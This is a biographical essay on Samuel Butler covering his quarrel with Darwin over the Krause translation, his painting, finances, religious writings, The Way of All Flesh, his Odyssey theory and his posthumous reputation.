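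Biologists have since answered Romanes's question, and their answer counts against Butler. Animals pass on genes through eggs and sperm, and biologists know of no process that turns the changes learning makes in a brain into matching changes in those genes. A chick can break its shell because it inherits genes that build a suitable bill, muscles and nervous system, and natural selection has favoured those genes. There may be limited exceptions, as some experimenters have reported that worms pass on a learned avoidance of a harmful bacterium for a few generations, though other laboratories have had trouble repeating the result. Even if the result holds, inheriting such an avoidance is very different from inheriting a practised skill. Darwin also wrongly believed that acquired characters could be inherited, but his main theory, unlike Butler's, did not depend on it.

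Butler later received some credit, first from the botanist Francis Darwin, who cited *Life and Habit* in an 1891 paper on rhythm in plants and again in a 1901 lecture. In 1908, as president of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, he quoted Butler's translation of Hering and said that Butler had reached a similar theory independently. Biologists had more doubts about natural selection then than they have now, which made Butler easier to take seriously. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson later called him "the ablest contemporary critic of Darwinian evolution". Bateson joked that Butler had probably never looked at any animal except his own cat, but valued his remarks on how habit saves effort and his refusal to leave mind out of biology.

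### The essay that changed

In February 1879 the German journal *Kosmos* printed an essay on Erasmus Darwin by Ernst Krause. On 9 March Darwin asked Krause for permission to have it translated, and W. S. Dallas agreed to translate it. Krause revised and greatly enlarged the essay before it went to Dallas. Butler's *Evolution, Old and New* came out on 3 May, and ten days later Darwin sent Krause a copy. Darwin wrote to Krause on 9 June that he hoped Krause would not waste "much powder & shot" on Butler, whose work he called "merely ephemeral". Krause still attacked Butler, without naming him.

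The English book, *Erasmus Darwin*, appeared in November, with a life of Erasmus by Darwin and the essay by Krause. Darwin's preface presented the essay as a translation of the *Kosmos* article. In footnotes, Darwin vouched for the translation's accuracy and noted that Butler's book had appeared since Krause's article. But the last six pages were new, and in the final sentence Krause said that the wish to revive Erasmus Darwin's system showed "a weakness of thought and a mental anachronism". Anyone who trusted the preface would think that Krause had written this before he could have read Butler. A reviewer in the *Pall Mall Gazette* quoted the sentence with approval as the conclusion of the essay.

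Butler sent to Germany for the original and could not find the passage. On 2 January 1880 he wrote to Darwin (*From Samuel Butler*), politely asking which edition of *Kosmos* contained it. Darwin's wife Emma wrote at the top of the letter, "it means war we think". Darwin replied (*To Samuel Butler 3 January 1880*) that Krause had altered the essay before Dallas translated it. He said this was "so common a practice" that he had not thought to mention it, but he regretted the omission and would correct it if there was a reprint.

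Darwin added that he had arranged the translation before Butler's book was announced. In fact, the book was announced on 22 February, and Darwin did not write to Krause until 9 March. He was probably mistaken rather than dishonest, because he said he remembered the order of events from Dallas telling him about the advertisement, and Dallas did not mention the book to him until May.

Butler was not satisfied, and on 31 January he took the matter to the *Athenaeum*, a literary weekly. His letter, *Evolution Old and New* (1880), had the same title as his book. In it he listed the new pages and accused Darwin of concealing the revision so that an attack on Butler would pass for an unbiased opinion. He also pointed out that the *Popular Science Review*, whose editor was Dallas, the translator, had taken Krause's last sentence as an obvious reference to him.

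### Two letters Darwin did not send

Darwin drafted two replies to the *Athenaeum*. While looking through his papers, he had found a proof of the preface with a passage saying that Krause "has added largely to his essay as it appeared in Kosmos" and apologising for the overlap between Krause's account of Erasmus's life and his own. Darwin had then decided to cut most of Krause's biographical material. Krause agreed and asked him to strike out the passage, and Darwin did so. In a letter to Krause on 4 February 1880, Darwin admitted "a great error" but said that the sentence about the revision had been "accidentally omitted".

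That is only partly true. Darwin removed the passage on purpose, and the accident was that he failed to notice what else went with it. As Jones later pointed out, its removal changed the meaning of both footnotes. The one about accuracy now seemed to refer to the February essay, and the one about Butler seemed to rule out any influence from his book.

Darwin's family were divided over whether he should reply. His son-in-law Richard Litchfield wrote an imaginary answer from Butler to show the danger of replying. Darwin had told Butler that it never occurred to him to mention the revision, but he would now be telling the public that he had mentioned it in proof. The biologist T. H. Huxley advised him to burn the draft. Darwin wrote back that he felt "like a man condemned to be hung who has just got a reprieve", and published no reply.

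Butler told the story again in *Unconscious Memory*. Francis and some of his brothers then wanted to put a correction slip into the unsold copies of *Erasmus Darwin*, but the critic Leslie Stephen advised against it. He argued that authors often revise articles for republication and that Butler had suffered no injury. This missed Butler's point, which was about the misleading date, not the revision. Butler had said in *Unconscious Memory* that a letter to a newspaper and such a slip would have ended the matter.

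Butler was right that the text had changed and that the preface misled readers, but he was wrong to see a plot. Darwin had asked for the translation two months before Butler's book came out, had urged Krause to go easy on Butler, and had disclosed the revision in a proof of the preface. Butler could not have known about the letters or the proof, and Darwin's one reply to him made the omission sound deliberate. Darwin kept his dignity by not replying again, but this gave Butler no reason to change his mind.

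### The correction and the pamphlet

Darwin died on 19 April 1882. Two days later, in a preface to the second edition of *Evolution, Old and New*, Butler wrote that he still believed Darwin had treated him badly, but that "Mr. Darwin may have been right and I wrong". Francis did not see this preface until 1910. In the second edition of *Erasmus Darwin* (1887), he kept his father's promise by adding a note that Darwin had "accidentally omitted to mention" Krause's revision and that the additions included an allusion to Butler's book. Butler, who still knew nothing of the proof, said in print that Francis had made nonsense of his father's preface.

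In June 1910, eight years after Butler's death, Francis sent the drafts and letters to Jones, who published the story the next year as *Charles Darwin and Samuel Butler: A Step towards Reconciliation*. Barlow reprints the pamphlet in full. Jones gave up Butler's charge that Darwin had undertaken the biography of Erasmus because of *Evolution, Old and New*. Francis conceded that his father had handled the complaint badly, and both agreed that the preface contained an error. Francis also told Jones that he had often regretted not going to see Butler at the start to talk it over.

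## How did he live in London, and why did fame come mostly after his death?

Butler reached London in August 1864 and took rooms in Clifford's Inn, off Fleet Street, where he lived until his death thirty-eight years later. For £23 a year he had a sitting-room, a bedroom, a painting-room and a pantry, and he fetched his water from a tap in the court. He had come home to paint, and for the next twelve years he thought of painting as his profession and of writing as a sideline.

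### The painter

He began that year with *Family Prayers*, a comic picture of a household at worship in the drawing-room at Langar. He never finished it, and the carpet is an impossible shape because he grew tired of painting the pattern. Jones (1919) reports in *Samuel Butler, Author of Erewhon* that years later Butler wrote across the painted ceiling that copying had been his mistake and that he should have kept to his own ideas.

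Instead he took lessons, first at Cary's school in Bloomsbury and at South Kensington, and from 1867 at Heatherley's in Newman Street. He went out little because he found it almost impossible to combine society with work. Between the late 1860s and 1876 he showed about a dozen pictures at the Royal Academy. The most successful was *Mr. Heatherley's Holiday* (1874), which the Academy hung "on the line", or at eye level, and which is now in the Tate. Heatherley never took holidays. When the school closed he stayed behind to mend its skeleton, which the students damaged by dressing it up and dancing with it, according to St John's College, Cambridge's *Mr Heatherley’s Holiday*. Butler photographed him doing this as a study for the picture. In a letter quoted in St John's College, Cambridge's *Mr Heatherley Himself*, Butler recalled a student asking how long a man could hope to go on improving.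 Heatherley answered that he could as long as he was not satisfied with his own work.

Both pictures are jokes about rooms Butler knew well, which gives some support to his view that copying had held him back. But writing was a better use of his time. When he ran short of money in 1876, he painted harder than ever, hoping to produce something he could sell, and worked on *Life and Habit*, the book that interested him more, only in his spare hours. After it was published he painted only on holiday, according to An Encyclopaedia of New Zealand.

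### Where the money went

The £8,000 that Butler had left in New Zealand at 10 per cent brought him £800 a year, far more than he needed. He gave a quarter of this income to Charles Pauli, the lawyer who had sailed home with him. Butler had promised Pauli £100 for the voyage and £200 a year for three years, until he could qualify as a barrister. Pauli was to repay him out of the £4,000 or £5,000 that he expected to inherit when his parents died.

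Pauli qualified in 1867. A friend in Christchurch then urged him to come back and practise there, and when Butler agreed that he should go, Pauli burst into tears. Butler was astonished and went on paying him. He kept no accounts and took no receipts, but later estimated that he had given Pauli more than £3,500 by 1881. Pauli came to lunch and said he was earning nothing. He did not tell Butler where he lived, and Butler never tried to find out because he knew Pauli preferred it that way.

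In the early 1870s a college friend from a banking family persuaded Butler to call in his New Zealand mortgages and buy shares in several new companies. The shares were supposed to pay 30 or 40 per cent, which on £8,000 would have been £2,400 to £3,200 a year. Butler became a director of one of the companies, the Canada Tanning Extract Company, and spent about eighteen months of 1874 and 1875 in Canada trying to rescue it. It failed, and by 1876 he had only about £2,000 left. Even at 10 per cent that would have earned £200 a year, the sum he had first promised Pauli, and in British government stock little more than £60.

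His time in Canada did lead to one good poem, "A Psalm of Montreal". In a Montreal museum he had found a cast of the *Discobolus*, the Greek statue of a discus thrower, stored among unused objects because somebody thought it vulgar, and he made fun of this in the poem.

For the next ten years he was seriously short of money. He and his father quarrelled over an allowance, and in 1879 he told his father only that he had helped Pauli from time to time, when he had in fact been supporting him. His money troubles ended when his father died in December 1886. Butler could now also sell some land in Shrewsbury that his grandfather had left him, and he named one of the new streets there after Alfred Cathie, whom he had just hired as his clerk. He paid his friend Henry Festing Jones, a solicitor and later his biographer, £200 a year to give up the law and help him. Jones says Butler bought himself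 a pair of hair brushes and a larger wash-hand basin. Most mornings Butler walked to the British Museum, spent an hour revising and indexing his notes, and wrote until half past one.

In 1897 Butler read in *The Times* that Pauli was dead. (Some accounts wrongly date the death to 1892.) Butler then learned that Pauli had been earning a good living for years. *The Press*, summarising Jones's memoir, gives £800 to £900 a year at Pauli's best and about £500 towards the end, while the critic Edmund Gosse, in an essay on the same memoir, says more than £1,000 for nearly twenty years. Pauli left £9,000, none of it to Butler, and other men had been supporting him too. Gosse calls him a scoundrel. The original bargain was probably honest, since Butler never doubted that Pauli had meant to repay him. But it is hard to excuse Pauli for continuing to take the money after Butler had become the poorer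 man.

### One supposed miracle

Butler's religious doubts had begun with infant baptism, but by 1862, after studying the New Testament in Greek on his sheep run, he had also decided that Jesus did not die on the cross. He printed his reasons anonymously in 1865 in a forty-eight-page pamphlet, *The Evidence for the Resurrection of Jesus Christ*. In the preface he complained that hardly anybody, clergymen included, could say how St Matthew's account of the Resurrection differs from St John's without looking it up.

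Butler set the other miracles aside. If Jesus died and came back to life, they hardly matter by comparison, and if he did not, they are not enough to support Christianity. Butler then went through the story as the gospels tell it. The soldiers took the bodies down early because of the Passover. The two thieves were still alive, so the soldiers broke their legs to hasten their deaths. They thought Jesus was already dead and did not break his legs, though one of them wounded him with a spear. Pilate was surprised that he had died so soon. Joseph of Arimathea, a rich friend, put the body in his own tomb. About thirty-six hours later the tomb was empty, and people then saw Jesus alive.

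Butler pointed out that no gospel mentions anyone examining the body, and that even doctors have mistaken a faint for death. He concluded that Jesus had fainted and had recovered in Joseph's care. He admitted that a man was unlikely to survive execution, but thought it even less likely that a dead man would come back to life. He thought the apostles were honest, uneducated men who believed they had seen a miracle, and that this belief alone was enough to explain everything that followed.

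Butler overlooked the possibility that Jesus did die and that the reports of an empty tomb and later appearances grew out of visions or legend. His conclusion required him to trust the gospels on small points, such as Pilate's surprise, while rejecting them on the main one. The German theologian David Friedrich Strauss had just published a strong objection to such theories, arguing that a man who crept out of a tomb half dead and in need of nursing could never have convinced his followers that he had conquered death. Butler's idea that one supposed miracle can start a religion is much better, and it does not depend on Jesus having only fainted.

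In 1873 he enlarged the pamphlet into *The Fair Haven*, presented as the work of the late John Pickard Owen, with a memoir by Owen's brother. Butler had invented both men. Owen sets out to defend the Resurrection by first stating the case against it in full. Butler made the objections powerful and the answers feeble, but he wrote with such apparent sincerity that some religious reviewers recommended the book as a real defence of the faith. This amused Butler, though satire is unlikely to change the minds of targets who mistake it for support. He couldn't keep the secret for long, and the second edition carried his name. Gosse thought the sarcasm lumbering and the book an epitome of all that was most unpleasing in Butler.

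Butler returned to the subject at the end of his life in *Erewhon Revisited* (1901). The hero of the first book, now called Higgs, goes back to Erewhon and finds the people worshipping him. He had escaped in a balloon, and they believe he went up to ask his heavenly father for rain. He attends the dedication of a temple to himself. As in the pamphlet, there was no miracle and most of the believers are honest. But Butler added two professors, Hanky and Panky, who have benefited from the new religion and don't want its god to come back. Higgs also discovers he has a son, and risks his life to earn the young man's love. Jones suspects that Butler could write so tenderly about this because he had always wanted such a father.

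### *The Way of All Flesh*

The memoir in *The Fair Haven* was partly a trial run for a novel. Eliza Savage, the friend from Heatherley's who had read *Erewhon* in manuscript, kept telling Butler to write one, and in 1873 he began, sending it to her as he went along. She thought the opening perfect, but asked whether the narrator was "an impartial historian or a special pleader". The narrator was supposed to be seventy-three, and she said that no old man would talk like that unless he were constantly in Butler's company. Butler made him younger and kept closer to the facts. He broke off to go to Canada, took the book up again in 1878, disliked it, and finished it in 1884 at her urging. He always meant to revise it, but never touched it again after she died in February 1885.

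The narrator, Edward Overton, tells the story of four generations of the Pontifex family. John is a contented village carpenter who builds his own organ. His son George makes a fortune in publishing and bullies his own son, Theobald, into the Church. Theobald bullies his son Ernest, the hero. Ernest becomes a clergyman and moves into a poor part of London to convert his neighbours, but loses his faith. A fellow curate runs off with his money, and he goes to prison after mistaking a respectable lodger for a prostitute. When he comes out, he breaks with his parents and marries their former maid. She drinks, and the marriage ends when he learns that she already has a husband. At twenty-eight he inherits a fortune from his aunt Alethea and becomes a writer, though his books are unpopular.

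Butler based the home life of the Pontifexes on his own. Jones says that Butler portrayed his father and mother as accurately as he could in Ernest's parents, Theobald and Christina. Butler's parents owned a book that advised them to break a child's will early. In the novel, when Ernest, as a small boy, sings "tum" for "come" in a hymn, his father takes this for disobedience and beats him. Jones did not know whether this had happened to Butler, but he knew that the hymn came from Butler's childhood, and thought the beating typical. Butler copied Christina's farewell letter in the novel from one that his mother wrote to her two sons in 1841, when she feared she would die in childbirth. She survived and kept the letter in her desk for the rest of her life, and Butler received it when she died in 1873.

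Butler invented other parts. He refused ordination, while Ernest accepts it and is then in the harder position of having to get out. Ernest also goes to prison, which Butler never did. Robinson points out that Ernest's escape from his old life begins on 30 September 1859, almost exactly when Butler sailed for New Zealand, so prison and the London poor take the place of the colony in the novel. Alethea is tall, handsome and rich, although Eliza Savage, on whom she was based, was a short, plain and lame governess.

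Butler's main target in *The Way of All Flesh* was the power that Victorian fathers had over their children. Theobald believes that he beats his son Ernest for the boy's own good, and Theobald's father, George, threatens to cut his sons out of his will whenever they displease him. Christina, Ernest's mother, is gentler, but she coaxes secrets out of him on the sofa and passes them on to Theobald. Both parents are sure that they love Ernest, and he finds them hard to resist because he long assumes that the fault must be his. Overton, the narrator, blames the system rather than unusual wickedness, since George made Theobald what he is. Ernest's bleak remedy is to send his own two children to live with a bargeman's family, so that he cannot treat them as his father treated him.

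Butler returned to his pamphlet when he attacked the Church. Ernest tries to convert a tinker, who asks him to tell the story of the Resurrection as St John gives it. Ernest mixes up the four gospels, and the tinker sends him away to learn the differences between them. Butler used to put the same question to clergymen, and it starts Ernest on the reading that ends his belief.

R. A. Streatfeild, Butler's executor, saw *The Way of All Flesh* as a practical illustration of *Life and Habit*. On that book's theory, Ernest shares his ancestors' experience, which is one reason the narrator, Overton, begins with Ernest's great-grandfather, a carpenter. The carpenter does well without thinking about it, while Ernest's father, Theobald, tries hard to be good and makes everybody miserable. The happiest character is Towneley, a rich and handsome young man who does the right thing by instinct. Readers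 usually connect him with Pauli, who had once seemed to Butler "everything I should like myself to be".

It is less certain whether the book is fair to the real parents. Gosse pointed out that Butler's letters from school and college show none of the hatred he later said he had always felt, though Gosse admitted that boys seldom write frankly to their parents. Jones met Butler only in the 1870s, after Butler's mother had died, and relied heavily on what Butler told him. In 1883 Butler wrote of his quarrel with his father, "I am not at all sure that the fault is more his than mine." The portrait of George Pontifex was certainly unfair to the man Butler had in mind, his grandfather the bishop. Butler had drawn it from hearsay, and when he read his grandfather's papers a few years later, he came to admire him so much that he wrote his life in two volumes (1896). Gosse's description of the novel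 as "a romance founded on recollection" seems right.

The ending is also a weakness. Butler shows how fathers use money to control their sons, then frees his hero with a legacy. He knew from experience how much depended on money, and when he finished the book he was still waiting for his own father to die.

That also helps explain why he did not publish. He could hardly print such a book while his father was alive and he needed his father's help, and after his father died in 1886 his two sisters were still living. Streatfeild published it in 1903. He explained that two early chapters had disappeared and he had reconstructed them from Butler's notes, but he also cut and altered a good deal elsewhere. Readers had only his version until 1964, when Daniel Howard edited the original manuscript under Butler's full title, *Ernest Pontifex or The Way of All Flesh*. Howard's text is closer to what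 Butler wrote, though the manuscript was itself a draft that Butler had hoped to improve.

### Italian shrines and the *Odyssey*

Butler spent most summers in northern Italy and the Italian-speaking part of Switzerland. *Alps and Sanctuaries* (1881) describes these holidays, with more than eighty illustrations, nearly all his own, and short passages of Handel's music chosen to suit the scenery. In *Ex Voto* (1888) he wrote about the Sacro Monte at Varallo, a hillside of chapels in which life-sized statues depict the life of Christ. He had promised to write the book, and could hardly back out after the townspeople gave him a public dinner in 1887. He photographed the statues and helped to make one of their sculptors, Tabachetti, better known by identifying him as the Flemish artist Jean de Wespin. Gosse thought these books charming and could not understand why people neglected them.

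Butler went back to the Greek text of the *Odyssey* to check the story for an oratorio about Ulysses that he and Jones were composing in the style of Handel. In August 1891 he decided that a woman had written the poem. He thought the poet understood women and household matters far better than men's work, and he noticed blunders such as a ship with a rudder at both ends. He also believed that she had based both Ithaca, the hero's home, and Scheria, where he is shipwrecked, on one place. He searched the Admiralty charts for a coast with the right features, found it at Trapani in western Sicily, and then went there and found more to support his theory. He set out his case in *The Authoress of the Odyssey* (1897), and suggested that the poet had drawn herself as the princess Nausicaa.

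Classical scholars did not take the theory seriously. Men also make mistakes about ships, and anyone who searches a long coastline for a harbour, some islands and a mountain will probably find them. Twentieth-century research also traced much of the poem's language to generations of oral performers, which makes the poem harder to read as one person's description of home. But nobody knows who composed it, so Butler was right that scholars had simply assumed it was a man. Robert Graves later based a novel, *Homer's Daughter* (1955), on the theory.

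### Fame

Butler set out for Sicily again on Good Friday 1902, although he knew he was too ill to travel. He got no farther than Palermo, and Cathie brought him back to London, to a nursing home in St John's Wood. A few days before his death he felt better, and told Jones that recovery would be inartistic, because a career that began with *Erewhon* ought to close with *Erewhon Revisited*. He died on 18 June, aged sixty-six. Jones and Cathie buried his ashes under some shrubs at Woking crematorium, without a stone, as he had wished.

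At his death few people outside his own circle knew much about him beyond *Erewhon*. He had usually paid to publish his own books, and in nearly every one he took up a new subject and told the experts they were wrong. He said that he could not help his isolation. The *Spectator*'s reviewer of Jones's memoir replied that he "hugged it at every turn", and the reviewer had a point, since Butler rarely praised a living writer and dismissed many dead ones unread. Another reason for his obscurity was that he had kept his best novel unpublished for seventeen years.

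Critics praised *The Way of All Flesh* in 1903, but it did not reach a second edition for five years. George Bernard Shaw, who had helped Butler find a publisher for *Erewhon Revisited*, complained in the preface to *Major Barbara* that such an extraordinary study of English life had made so little impression. His complaint did a great deal for the novel's reputation. In 1924 Virginia Woolf named it among the first signs of the change in human character that she said had come about in 1910. V. S. Pritchett later called it one of the time bombs of literature.

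Jones's selection from the *Note-Books* (1912) presented Butler as a talker, in short remarks on subjects from God to omelettes. Jones had polished the remarks. According to Wikipedia's *Henry Festing Jones*, critics have complained that he made Butler sound like a cross between Oscar Wilde and Dr Johnson, and P. N. Furbank objected to his efforts to make Butler respectable. Jones's 1919 memoir of Butler won the first James Tait Black prize.

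By then Butler was fashionable, which irritated some critics. The *Spectator*'s reviewer thought the memoir showed that the characters in *The Way of All Flesh* were mostly "photographs" rather than works of imagination. He also thought it cruel of Butler to attack relatives who were not good at answering back, and regretted that young modernists treated his least admirable books as gospel. Malcolm Muggeridge was even more hostile in *The Earnest Atheist* (1936), where he presented Butler as the ultimate Victorian rather than a rebel against the age.

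Scholars now take a middle view. Robinson thinks much of what Butler wrote between the two *Erewhon* books was misguided, but considers him ahead of his time in his plain prose translations of Homer, his lectures to working men and his refusal to accept Darwin uncritically. Others have studied work that earlier admirers skipped. Elinor Shaffer wrote a book on his painting and photography in 1988, and James Paradis's collection *Samuel Butler, Victorian against the Grain* (2007) covers his science, art and travel writing as well as his fiction. Sue Zemka wrote in 2002 that *Erewhon*'s Book of the Machines has "a canonical status" among science fiction writers. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), a past revolt against thinking machines is called the Butlerian Jihad.
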